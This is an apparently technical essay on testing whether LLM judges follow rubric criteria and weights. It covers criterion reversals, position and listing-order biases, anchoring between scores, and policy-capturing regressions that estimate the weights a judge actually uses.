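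The judges did less well when the prompt asked for bad examples and told them to rate poor answers higher. On one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the original preferences fell from 85.4% to 30.9%, so it mostly complied. Llama 3 8B Instruct's agreement fell only from 88.3% to 86.5%, so the instruction had little effect. Yet its 85.0% on the reversible pairs shows that it could use a criterion, so a judge that fails to follow a bizarre reversal may still follow a reasonable one.

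The advantage of fixed answers disappears if the answers change along with the criterion. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 50 principles, such as preferring clear and concise language, and found that existing models adapted poorly to them. But for each principle and request, ten language models wrote new answers intended to follow that principle. A judge could therefore do fairly well by preferring answers from the most capable model, whatever the principle.

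### Uyar's criterion families

Uyar's *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* uses a more complete version of the test. Each "criterion family" pairs the same question and two answers with four criteria: a base criterion, two paraphrases of it, and a reversal that should change the winner. The judge gets credit for a family only if it is right on all four.

In the first task, QA-Key, the criterion is an answer key, and the reversal replaces the key with a wrong one. For the currency of São Tomé and Príncipe, for example, the key changes from the dobra to the Eastern Caribbean dollar. The task requires little more than matching an answer to a key. Both judges got every base case right, and Qwen2.5-14B got 98.3% of whole families right, compared with 97.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Failures were occasional. On the São Tomé question, Qwen stuck with the dobra regardless of the key.

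The second task, BioRubric, is closer to a conflict pair. The judge compares two short biographies of the same person. Both are true, so the judge can't choose between them on correctness. They share an occupation and differ in one other fact, such as a notable work, an award or a field. In one family, Loretta Graziano Breuning's field is happiness in one biography and management in the other. The base rubric gives more weight to happiness, and the reversed rubric gives more to management.

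Uyar presented every version in both answer orders, without asking for reasoning, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B". The biography with the higher average log-probability over the two orders counted as the model's choice, and a tie counted as wrong. The table shows the results on 600 BioRubric families.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base criterion right | 0.783 | 0.727 |
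| All four versions right | 0.498 | 0.217 |
| Reversal right, if the base was right | 0.740 | 0.429 |
| Both paraphrases right, if the base was right | 0.896 | 0.775 |
| Choice changes when the answers swap places | 0.292 | 0.944 |

### How much of the gap is ordinary error

Uyar's headline result is the drop from the first row to the second, from 0.783 to 0.498 for Qwen and from 0.727 to 0.217 for Llama. Getting four things right is harder than getting one right, however, even for a judge that follows every criterion and makes random mistakes. Four independent trials at Qwen's base accuracy would all succeed only 38% of the time:

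$$0.783^4 \approx 0.38, \qquad 0.727^4 \approx 0.28.$$

Qwen did better than that, presumably because when a family's base version is easy, its paraphrases tend to be easy too. Qwen's drop is therefore weak evidence that it neglects the criterion. Llama did worse than its 28%.

The third row of the table is more informative. If mistakes were independent and reversals were no harder than base versions, a judge's figure in this row would match its base accuracy. A judge that ignored the rubric would score 0, because it would never get both versions right. Qwen's 0.740 is close to its base accuracy of 0.783, so it usually followed the change. Llama's 0.429 is far below its base accuracy of 0.727. It got the base right in roughly 436 families and the reversal right in about 187 of those, which is less than the half expected from coin tosses.

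Uyar also compares the third row with the fourth and concludes that judges fail to respond to real changes more often than they overreact to rewording. The comparison is biased toward that conclusion. A judge that had picked the right biography for a bad reason would keep picking it after a paraphrase and score perfectly on the fourth row. Keeping that choice after a real change would give it zero on the third.

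BioRubric also can't show whether a judge combines criteria. Each biography has one fact that the other lacks, so the one with the more heavily weighted fact should win. A judge that looked only for the largest weight would get every family right. Detecting such a judge would require pairs in which the answer that is behind on the heaviest criterion should win, like the readable 70 °C answer against the 85 °C one.

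A judge can also give more correct verdicts after a change of criteria without weighing the criteria as intended. *JudgeProfile* built rubrics from the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels in each dataset. With these rubrics, Qwen3.5-4B agreed with the labels more often, but the weights estimated from its verdicts moved further from the target. The rubrics didn't specify how much each attribute should count, so the judge didn't violate any instruction.

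### Answer order and the stricter prompt

Llama's biggest problem on BioRubric was position bias. It chose the first biography in 92% of presentations, and swapping the order changed its choice in 94% of cases. It still scored 0.727 on the base criterion because Uyar averaged its probabilities over the two orders. When Llama picks the first biography both times, the average favours the one it picked more confidently, which was usually the right one. The rubric therefore influenced Llama's probabilities, but seldom enough to change its choice. In ordinary use, where the evaluator sees one order and gives one verdict, the rubric would have had almost no effect on the result.

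Qwen was steadier, but its choice changed with the order most often on the reversals (38.8% of cases, compared with 29.3% on the base versions). Order doesn't explain all of Qwen's failures. In the 184 families where its choice never depended on order, its whole-family score was 0.217 below its base accuracy. Uyar inspected 50 failures by each model and attributed 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's to order. Another 15 of Qwen's, but only 3 of Llama's, were failures to follow the criterion. Uyar counted failures that fit both descriptions as order effects, so failures to follow the criterion may be undercounted.

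The results on the pineapple-style pairs suggest that the comparison format contributed to Llama's poor performance. On those pairs, the slightly older Llama 3 8B Instruct scored each answer separately, so neither answer could benefit from coming first. Llama 3 8B Instruct got both criteria right in at least 70% of pairs. The tasks differ too much to be sure that the format explains the difference, but scoring the biographies separately would be an easy check.

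A stricter prompt, which told the judge to follow the criterion exactly, raised Qwen's base accuracy to 0.863 and its whole-family score to 0.670, but lowered Llama's to 0.577 and 0.132. With this prompt, Qwen got the reversal right 85% of the time after a correct base verdict, and Llama chose the first biography in 99.4% of presentations. Both are small models from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the judges of late 2026.

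### Predicting the verdict without the answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* measures how well a judge's verdicts can be predicted from the criterion alone. Four models answered HealthBench questions, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each answer met each criterion. A small classifier then learned to predict these verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the question or the answer.

The classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on "met" and on "not met", ranged from 80.1% to 88.1% depending on which model had written the answers. Guessing would give 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading because, on Gemma's answers, always predicting the more common verdict would be right 89.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the classifier.

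This doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers. Some criteria are hard to meet. If a criterion requires the exact starting dose of a particular drug, we can guess that a small model's answer will fail it. HealthBench also includes criteria that describe faults, such as being too wordy, which a decent answer should not meet. The words "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as not met, but a careful judge could produce the same pattern.

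The study also included two experiments that tested whether the judge responded to what it read. In the one that changed the answers, the verdict reversed as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. In another 44%, the judge gave both answers the same verdict, which was "met" about as often as "not met".

The other experiment kept the answer and reversed the criterion, using Mistral-7B to rewrite the criteria for 1,000 conversations. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. The judge rated both versions of the criterion "not met" in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases, and this time it almost never rated both "met".

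A judge that rarely marks any criterion as "met" would produce this pattern. For the Gemma answers, the judge found one version of the criterion met in 133 of the 1,000 cases and the other in 51. If the two verdicts were unrelated, both versions would be met in about 7 cases, and the actual number was 8. For the Llama answers, the expected number was 29 and the actual number was 31. The judge's verdict on a criterion therefore barely predicted its verdict on the reversed version. If the two versions were true opposites, exactly one should have been met in every case.

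### When the reversal is not a reversal

Many of the rewritten criteria may not have been true opposites of the originals. Suppose the original criterion is "names the correct starting dose" and the reversal is "names an incorrect starting dose". An answer that mentions no dose meets neither, so a judge is right to mark both "not met". The proper opposite is "does not name the correct starting dose". The problem is worse for criteria with several parts. If the original asks for the right class of drug and the right dose, and the rewrite reverses only the dose, an answer with the wrong class of drug fails both versions.

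The researchers inspected the rewritten criteria by hand and judged that they preserved the intended reversal. Reading the criteria can easily miss this kind of fault, because "correct dose" and "incorrect dose" look like opposites, but an answer that gives no dose meets neither. It is safer to have people judge each answer under both versions, without telling them which is the original, and to keep only the cases where their verdict reverses.

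Blind checks do find faulty edits. Annotators checking Chen and colleagues' edits to scientific claims confirmed 246 of the 288 meant to change the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues kept only 96 of the 190 edits meant to leave the verdict unchanged. Nearly all the edits lost from this second group lengthened the claim, and that category was dropped because the annotators couldn't agree on it. Part of the problem was filler such as "as is well known", which adds an assertion that isn't in the evidence. Changing the instructions to the model that wrote the edits didn't stop the filler, but a program that searched for a fixed list of such phrases largely did.

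Paraphrasing the criteria carries the same risk. Rewording "clarity counts for more than correctness" as "clarity comes first" changes a weighted sum into something close to a lexicographic rule, where correctness matters only when answers are equally clear. A judge that changes its verdict after this rewording may have followed both prompts correctly.

About 15% of Chen and colleagues' intended changes were faulty. If the HealthBench reversals were faulty at the same rate, the faults would explain only a small part of the missing reversals. But Mistral-7B may well have made many more mistakes, so the share that reflects real neglect of the criterion is unknown. Faulty wording is much less likely to explain Llama's results on BioRubric, where the reversal only changes which of two facts carries more weight.

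## Separating the effect of being listed first from the effect of standing out

It is natural to list the most important criterion first, as the *J-Zero* prompt does with factual accuracy. If a judge given such a prompt picks the clumsy 70 °C answer over the clear 85 °C one, it may be following the stated priority, favouring whichever criterion comes first, or favouring correctness regardless of the prompt. To find out which, a tester has to change the order and the weights independently.

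### Crossing order with weight

The basic design needs four prompts. Two give correctness a weight of 70% and clarity 30%, and the other two reverse the weights. In each pair, one prompt lists correctness first and the other lists clarity first. The judge returns only a verdict. The prompts have to state the weights because a judge could otherwise reasonably interpret the order as a hint about priority. When the weights are stated, a judge that responds to the order is making a mistake.

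The answers should form conflict pairs in which swapping the weights reverses the winner. Let $e$ be the more correct answer's lead in correctness and $s$ the other answer's lead in clarity. The more correct answer wins at 70% and loses at 30% only if

$$0.7e > 0.3s \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3e < 0.7s, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{3}{7} < \frac{e}{s} < \frac{7}{3}.$$

The 85 °C answer and the clumsy 70 °C answer qualify, since each leads by three points on one criterion. The clumsy answer wins by 4.1 to 2.9 when correctness counts for 70%, and loses by the same margin when it counts for 30%. The more readable 70 °C answer, for which $e/s$ is 3, beats the 85 °C answer under both weightings. If a test consisted of pairs like this second one, a judge that followed the weights would seem to decide on correctness alone.

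The table shows how often the more correct answer would win, in per cent, if a judge had a single fixed habit.

| Habit | Correctness 70%, listed first | Correctness 70%, listed second | Correctness 30%, listed first | Correctness 30%, listed second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes by the first criterion | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Goes by the last criterion | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
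| Always goes by correctness | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always goes by clarity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the first column, where the heavier criterion is also listed first, three of the six habits produce a perfect result. A tester who used only that layout could not tell a judge that follows its instructions from one that considers only the first criterion on the list.

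### A worked example

Real judges mix these habits. Suppose a judge sees a large set of suitable pairs under all four prompts, with each pair in both answer orders, and the more correct answer wins this often (the numbers are invented):

| | Correctness listed first | Correctness listed second | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness weighted 70% | 90% | 84% | 87% |
| Correctness weighted 30% | 72% | 66% | 69% |
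| Mean | 81% | 75% | 78% |

The effects of weight and position are differences between averages:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{90+84}{2} - \frac{72+66}{2} = 18, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{90+72}{2} - \frac{84+66}{2} = 6.$$

Moving correctness to the top of the list has an effect of 6 percentage points, and raising its weight from 30% to 70% has an effect of 18. The judge therefore responds more to the weights than to the order, but the weight effect is far below the 100 points it would be if the judge followed the weights perfectly.

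A bigger problem is that the more correct answer wins 78% of the time overall. It should win half the time, since it should win under one weighting and lose under the other. The judge favors correctness itself, whatever weighting the prompt specifies. Guessing can't explain this, because it would bring the mean closer to 50%.

The judge's overall accuracy is 59%, but it is 87% when correctness has the larger weight and 31% when clarity does. Someone who tested the judge only on prompts that give correctness the larger weight would report 87% and probably think it works well.

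The example also shows what goes wrong when order and weight change together. If the heavier criterion always came first, the tester would compare 90% with 66% and estimate the effect of the weights at 24 points. If it always came second, they would compare 84% with 72% and estimate it at 12 points. The true effect is 18 points, halfway between the two estimates.

A judge with a fixed habit for each pair could produce all four cells of the table. It would pick the more correct answer in 66% of pairs and the clearer answer in 10%, whatever the prompt. It would follow the weights in another 18% and the order in the last 6%.

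Other mixtures can produce the same table, though. A judge whose four rates are 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% may follow the weights on half the pairs and the order on the other half, or it may guess whenever the weights and the order point to different criteria. Repeating each prompt would distinguish these explanations, because only a judge that guesses would change its verdict on the same pair.

### Where a pull towards one criterion comes from

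A mean of 78% doesn't prove that correctness is especially salient to the judge, because the judge may score the answers differently from the people who graded them. If it would give the clumsy 70 °C answer 4 for clarity instead of 2, a judge that follows the weights will pick that answer under both weightings. The tester can check this by asking for each component score in a separate query and recalculating the winners from those scores. If the winner still depends on the weights, the difference in scoring doesn't explain the result.

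Another check doesn't use written answers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) gives models pairs of options described only by four attributes, each low, medium or high. Every pair involves a trade-off, and the models see it with the attributes in two different orders and the labels A and B assigned both ways. The same abstract problem can be about drugs, policies or software, so "efficacy" in one version becomes "capability" in another.

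A tester could borrow this format and describe one option as high in correctness and low in clarity, and the other as the reverse. The levels are then symmetrical, so if the judge's choices don't split 50/50 when averaged over both weightings and both orders, the names of the criteria must be the cause. If the pull toward one criterion disappears in this version but persists with real answers, the cause is more likely to be how the judge reads the text.

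Clarity can also be the criterion that stands out. The same table would show an overall mean below 50% for a judge that favours polished writing. The design treats both biases alike, which is an advantage over tests where the correct answer is always supposed to win.

### How much a place on the list matters by itself

Studies of models writing text under a list of constraints give some idea of how list order might affect evaluators. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), most models complied more reliably with constraints near the start of the list, while the Claude and Gemini models and Mixtral-8x7B did better with later ones. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shuffled lists of two to twelve constraints and found that position had almost no effect. For any given list length, position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in compliance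 on average. Early constraints did slightly better at some lengths and late ones at others.

Shuffling may account for part of the disagreement. If a fixed list tends to end with its hardest items, their difficulty looks like an effect of position. Averaging over judges with opposite position biases can also hide each judge's bias. A tester should therefore shuffle the criteria and report the position effect for each judge separately.

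Judging also differs from writing under constraints. A writer can usually satisfy every constraint on the list, but the criteria in a conflict pair always compete, so a small difference in attention could decide the verdict. The constraint studies can't rule this out.

### Several scores in one reply

Order can also matter when the judge writes component scores, because earlier scores may influence later ones. The best-known evidence comes from Stureborg and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.979 between GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores, compared with 0.315 for people's scores.

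The human figure is a poor basis for comparison, however. People gave most of the summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, and when scores vary so little, their correlation with anything else tends to be low. Comparing these GPT-4 scores with the ones it gives when scoring one criterion per reply would be more informative. The experiment that changed the position of coherence in GPT-3.5-Turbo's reply is closer to what we need, but its results are not very regular. Agreement with experts was lower when coherence came third (0.359) than when it came last (0.368). Stureborg and colleagues advised asking for only one attribute at a time.

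In a much larger test, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*) had six open-weight judges score 96 stories on six criteria and 400 news summaries on four. The judges scored each text from 1 to 5 on every criterion in a single reply. To vary the order of the criteria, they repeatedly moved the first one to the end of the list until each had been in every place, then did the same with the list reversed. This gave twelve orders for the stories and eight for the summaries, with each criterion appearing twice in each place.

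For each judge and criterion, they used a Friedman test to check whether the score depended on the criterion's place on the list. The test compares the scores that the same text gets when the criterion is in different places, so differences in quality between texts don't affect the result. Of the 60 tests, 58 were significant, when chance alone would produce about three. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest mean scores across places, in points on the five-point scale.

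| Judge | Stories: average gap | Stories: largest gap | Summaries: average gap | Summaries: largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

These shifts are large for a change that should make no difference, and the bigger model in each family was not consistently steadier. The direction of the shifts depended on the judge, so listing a criterion first does not always raise its score. Qwen3.5-9B scored the stories' engagement 0.52 points above its usual level when engagement came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth, but other judges had different patterns.

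### Whether a shifted score changes the winner

Even a shift of 0.8 points doesn't change which of two answers wins if both gain equally. It matters when an answer has to reach a pass mark, or when the two answers are scored under different orders. Using the same set of randomised orders for both answers avoids the second problem.

Xu and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings. Averaging scores over the rotated orders gave a higher correlation than repeating one fixed order the same number of times, and the gain was statistically reliable in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, where the correlation rose from 0.201 to 0.290. Random orders did about as well as rotated ones, with a correlation of 0.283 in the same case and a difference of no more than 0.02 in any case.

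This improvement is weak evidence that the rotation removed a bias. Adding the same amount to every text's score doesn't change a correlation, so the gain must come from changes that differ between texts. Some of those changes probably come from averaging out noise. The judges ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so averaging ten runs of one fixed prompt is hardly better than using one run. Changing the order makes the scores vary between runs, so averaging them can reduce the noise.

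Random orders also avoid a small gap in the rotation. With four criteria A, B, C and D, the eight rotated orders never place A directly after C. This gap matters if a score depends mainly on the one just before it.

When Xu and colleagues rearranged the descriptions of the possible scores, such as what earns a 1 or a 5, the top-ranked answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. They didn't change the order of the criteria in that experiment, so these figures don't show how often reordering criteria changes the top-ranked answer.

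### Other evidence that order moves scores

Smaller studies with commercial models also found order effects. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked four OpenAI models to score a description of a business venture from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, thirty times in each of two orders. For each criterion, they calculated how far the scores would have to move, on average, to turn one set of thirty into the other. This distance averaged about 7 points across the ten criteria for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and about 2 for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

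The newer models look considerably steadier, and part of their 2-point distance is presumably noise, since the distance can't be negative. But the experiment used only one description. GPT-5's scores for the criteria also weren't independent. Asking it for all ten scores together, instead of one at a time, moved them by about 4.3 points on average, more than twice as much as changing the order did. So a judge's scores can be fairly insensitive to order even when the criteria affect one another.

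Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes a 2025 test by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Clarity scores were about 3.5% lower when clarity came last than when it came earlier, or roughly 0.14 points for an answer that would otherwise get a 4. This is smaller than most of the gaps in the open-weight judges, but it combines results from several models, so shifts in opposite directions would partly cancel out. In a separate comparison, one model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored only clarity, and 4 when it also scored other criteria.

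Order can affect classification too. When *Rating the Raters* (2026) reversed the order of the questions in a hate-speech survey, most of the models became less likely to rate comments as hateful.

When a judge scores a long list of criteria, even a modest rate of score changes can affect most answers. When *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* shuffled the criteria for answers to scientific questions, Qwen3-14B kept all its scores for only 26% of the answers, which corresponds to roughly one score in six changing.

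### Listing order and scoring order

None of these results establishes whether the shifts come from a criterion's place on the list or from the order in which the evaluator writes its scores. Xu and colleagues' prompt includes the instruction "evaluate in this order" with the list of criteria, so the first criterion listed is also the first one scored. They also didn't ask for a verdict, so their study clearly shows that order changes scores, but not whether the first criterion dominates a decision.

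Separating the effect of listing order from that of scoring order requires prompts in which the two orders differ. One version lists clarity first but asks for the correctness score first, and another lists correctness first but asks for the clarity score first. In two more versions, the orders match. Combining these four versions with the two sets of weights gives eight prompts, each of which asks for both scores and then a verdict.

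Suppose the more correct answer wins 80% of the time when the judge scores correctness first and 70% when it scores correctness second, regardless of the order in which the prompt lists the criteria. The 10-point difference then comes from scoring order. If the judge always scored the criteria in the order they were listed, a tester would find the same difference but couldn't tell which order caused it. And if being listed first helped a criterion by 5 points while being scored first hurt it by 5, the effects would cancel and the tester would find no difference.

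An output template that names the scores in order complicates the test because it is a second list of criteria. One solution is to keep the full list at the top of the conversation and ask for each score in a separate turn, so that the judge isn't told which criterion to score next until that turn.

The choice of output format can also remove one of the two influences:

| Output format | Can listing order affect the verdict? | Can scoring order affect the verdict? |
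|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | yes | no |
| Verdict, then scores | yes | no |
| Scores, then verdict | yes | yes |
| One criterion per query, combined by code | no | no |

A judge that reasons before answering may go through the criteria in its own order, so the second and third columns are strictly true only with reasoning switched off. Changing the format can also change the judgment. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4's mean score for a set of dialogues rose from 3.26 to 5.34 when it wrote its reasons before the score rather than after. It is therefore safest to compare position effects within each format, not win rates across formats.

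There is some reason to suspect that scoring order affects the scores. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* measured attention, which indicates how much a model draws on each earlier passage as it writes. In ten examples, when Qwen3-14B analyzed a criterion, it gave more attention to its analyses of other criteria (3.9% each, on average) than to those criteria in the original list (1.8% each). When writing the second analysis, it gave 16.8% of its attention to the first. But an analysis is probably longer than the criterion it discusses, and the extra length would attract more attention. Attention to a passage also doesn't prove that the passage changed the score.

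Xiong and colleagues expected judgments written in one reply to favour the same answer more often, for the same reason. They told four commercial judges to treat each criterion independently and asked for all the judgments at once. The effect on performance varied across judges, so they may not all have the problem to the same degree.

### Changing the first score directly

The most direct way to test whether one score anchors the next is to change the first score. With an open-weight model, a tester can take a judge's reply that begins with a clarity score of 5, replace the 5 with a 2, and let the judge continue from there. The answers, the criteria and both orders stay the same, so if the correctness score also falls, the edited clarity score must have influenced it. A general impression of the answer can't explain the drop.

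If earlier scores pull later ones towards them, scores on a criterion that usually gets low marks should rise when it follows criteria with high marks, and scores on one that usually gets high marks should fall when it follows criteria with low marks. Giving more weight to the top of the list should not by itself produce this pattern.

The nearest existing experiment used overall scores supposedly from an earlier round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* gave eight judges 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note saying that the text was a revision and giving a random number below 4 as its previous score. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the note, and the largest average drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

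The previous score may not have caused the whole drop in GPT-4.1's average. On one piece of creative writing, the average fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt said only that the text was a revision, and to 4.36 when the prompt added an attempt number and a previous score. Changing the previous score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. On a summary, however, each extra point in the previous score raised the new one by about 0.27 points.

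In the summary task, a warning to ignore the note removed the dependence on the value but not the overall drop, which was 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Telling GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately before scoring increased the drop to 0.63. A test of anchoring between criteria should therefore try several values for the first score and include a version in which the judge writes a comment of similar length with no number in it. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the earlier number affected the later score or whether any earlier judgment would have done the same.

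## Estimating the weights behind a judge's verdicts

The tests described so far show whether a criterion can change a verdict, but they don't estimate its weight, so their results can't be compared with an instructed weight of, say, 60%. Psychologists estimate the weights behind experts' judgments with a method called policy capturing. They show an expert many cases described by the same few features, record a rating for each case, and fit a regression that predicts the ratings from the features. The coefficients estimate how much each feature influenced the ratings. The method doesn't rely on people's accounts of their own reasoning, which are often wrong, and a language model's accounts may be wrong too.

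Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, called such models paramorphic, meaning they can reproduce a person's judgments without describing the thinking behind them. In 1968, Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer applied the method to nine radiologists, who rated the chance that a stomach ulcer was malignant in 96 cases. Each case listed which of seven signs were present, and all nine had learned to look for all seven. Only two radiologists showed statistical evidence of using every sign. Three used only three signs, and one used only two.

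### Fitting the weights

For numerical ratings, the model is a weighted sum of the features plus an error term, as in the formula in *Determinants of linear judgment*. A judge that picks a winner needs a version that predicts a choice. As before, let $x_k$ be answer A's lead on criterion $k$. The logistic form is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_k\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

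The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. If the judge always reads answer A first, $\beta_0$ measures the judge's preference for the first position.

The score differences between answers can come from people's grades or from the judge's own component scores, preferably collected in separate queries. A fit to people's grades shows how the real differences between answers affect the verdict, so the estimated weights also reflect any errors the judge missed. A fit to the judge's own scores shows only how it combines the differences it reported.

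Suppose the instructed weights are 60% for clarity and 40% for correctness, both on a 1–5 scale, and the fit gives coefficients of 2.4 for clarity and 0.4 for correctness. Dividing each by their sum gives the revealed weights:

$$\frac{2.4}{2.4+0.4} \approx 86\%, \qquad \frac{0.4}{2.4+0.4} \approx 14\%.$$

Under the instructions, one point of clarity should offset 1.5 points of correctness, but for this judge it offsets 6. In the earlier pair, A scores 5 for clarity and 2 for correctness, and B scores 4 and 5. A leads by one point on clarity and trails by three on correctness, so the weighted sum is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, and the judge picks A about 77% of the time, whereas the instructed rule picks B.

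### What can be compared

Only the ratio between coefficients can be compared across judges. A second judge with coefficients of 1.2 and 0.2 has the same revealed weights, 86% and 14%, but is less consistent, picking A in that pair 65% of the time. Comparing only the clarity coefficients would wrongly suggest that the first judge gives clarity twice as much weight.

The same problem affects comparisons between prompts or conditions. *Do nurses reason 'adaptively' in time limited situations* compares the coefficients estimated from nurses' judgments with and without time pressure. If time pressure only made the nurses less consistent, all their coefficients would shrink even though their priorities had not changed.

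If a judge is perfectly consistent, the best-fitting coefficients are infinite, so the software needs a penalty that keeps them small, and the pairs determine the ratio only within a range. Pairs close to a tie under the instructed weights narrow that range. If A leads by 3 on clarity and trails by 4 on correctness, it should win when clarity's weight is above 57% and lose when it is below. If A leads by 1 and trails by 2, the threshold is 67%. A consistent judge that picks A in the first pair and B in the second must have a clarity weight between those two figures.

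The revealed weights also depend on the scoring scales. If the same answers had clarity scores from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 5, each point would represent a smaller difference in clarity, and the coefficient would fall from 2.4 to about 1.07. Clarity's share would then be 73%, although the judge had not changed. A tester should therefore calculate the shares on the scales that the instructed weights refer to.

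Many statistics programs also report standardised coefficients, which multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its criterion in the data. These can hide the fault. If clarity leads have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the test pairs and correctness leads have one of 2, the standardised coefficients are 1.2 and 0.8. Their shares match the instructed 60% and 40% only because the pairs differ so little in clarity.

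In a study of 14 people, *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) changed how strongly the features of the cases were correlated. The coefficients per point did not change significantly, but the standardised coefficients and the simple correlations between features and ratings did. Some studies use these correlations instead of coefficients. For example, *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* divides each feature's correlation with the ratings by the sum of all the correlations. The resulting shares depend partly on which cases the researcher chose.

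### A weighted sum or a strict priority

A clarity weight of 86% doesn't show that a judge weighs the criteria, because on whole-number scales from 1 to 5, any weight above 80% picks the same winners as a lexicographic rule that puts clarity first. The weighted sum and the lexicographic rule differ in how consistent the judge is from one kind of pair to another. The table shows how often A would win under the fitted weighted sum, the lexicographic rule, and a judge that uses only clarity, with a 5% error rate for the last two.

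| A's lead in clarity | A's lead in correctness | Weighted sum | Clarity first, correctness to break ties | Clarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | over 99% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | −1 | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | −4 | 69% | 95% | 95% |
| 0 | 4 | 83% | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 95% | 50% |

The third row is the best test of weighing, because a judge that weighs correctness should be less likely to prefer a slightly clearer answer when that answer is much less correct. The last two rows show whether correctness breaks ties.

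To choose between the models, a tester fits each one on some of the questions and compares their predictions on the rest. The split should be by question, so that versions of one answer don't end up on both sides. A good score for the predictions is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual verdict, and lower is better. Counting correct predictions isn't enough, since the first two models favour A in every row. If A wins 69% of the pairs in the third row, the weighted sum scores 0.62 there and the lexicographic model 0.96.

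Both models may be wrong. Slovic (1969), in *Analyzing the expert judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors. Both did substantial configural processing, in which the effect of one factor depends on the others. A judge that applies a pass mark for correctness does the same, since clarity matters only among answers that pass. The comparison should therefore include a pass-mark model, or a weighted sum with an extra term for the product of the leads in correctness and clarity.

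### Why the scores must not rise and fall together

Suppose the clearer answer in every test pair is also the more correct one, by the same number of points. If that lead is $x$, the sum in the logistic model is

$$\beta_{\text{clar}}\,x + \beta_{\text{corr}}\,x = (\beta_{\text{clar}} + \beta_{\text{corr}})\,x.$$

When the two responses in a pair differ by the same amount on both criteria, only the sum of the coefficients affects the prediction. Coefficients of 2.4 and 0.4 therefore make the same predictions as 1.4 and 1.4, or 0.4 and 2.4. Collecting more of these pairs can't show which criterion the judge uses.

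With a high but imperfect correlation, the weights are identifiable in principle but very imprecise. For two criteria with a correlation of $r$, the variance of each estimated coefficient is larger by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.93, the factor is 7.4, so a tester needs about seven times as many pairs for the same precision. The 1982 finding that the coefficients per point stay the same doesn't solve this problem, because coefficients that are right on average can still vary widely from sample to sample.

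Designed pairs can remove the correlation between the leads on the two criteria. The six pairs from the four-version design include one conflict pair, in which the leads have opposite signs, and one pair in which the same answer leads on both criteria. These two cancel each other, and in the other four pairs one of the leads is zero, so the correlation is exactly zero if the sizes of the differences match. This holds for the differences the tester built in, but the judge's own scores for the same answers may still be correlated if it rates clear answers as more correct.

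### What *JudgeProfile* found in 21 judges

The largest study of this kind is *JudgeProfile*, from September 2026. Its dataset has 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. For each pair, 21 judges gave an overall verdict and then, in separate queries, chose which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy, warmth and verbosity. The judges answered each attribute question twice, with the order of the two answers swapped, which took 182.7 million queries. An attribute counted only if the judge chose the same answer both times.

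Judges that picked different winners still mostly agreed about the attributes. Across 19 of the judges, agreement was 91.9% when two judges picked the same winner and 85.9% when they picked different ones. Including the other two judges, which had a severe position bias, lowers the second figure to 83.6%. For one pair of answers about home workouts, eight judges preferred the answer that advised seeing a doctor and a trainer, and eleven preferred the answer that listed exercises. All 19 found the list more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reply about insight found the other answer more insightful.

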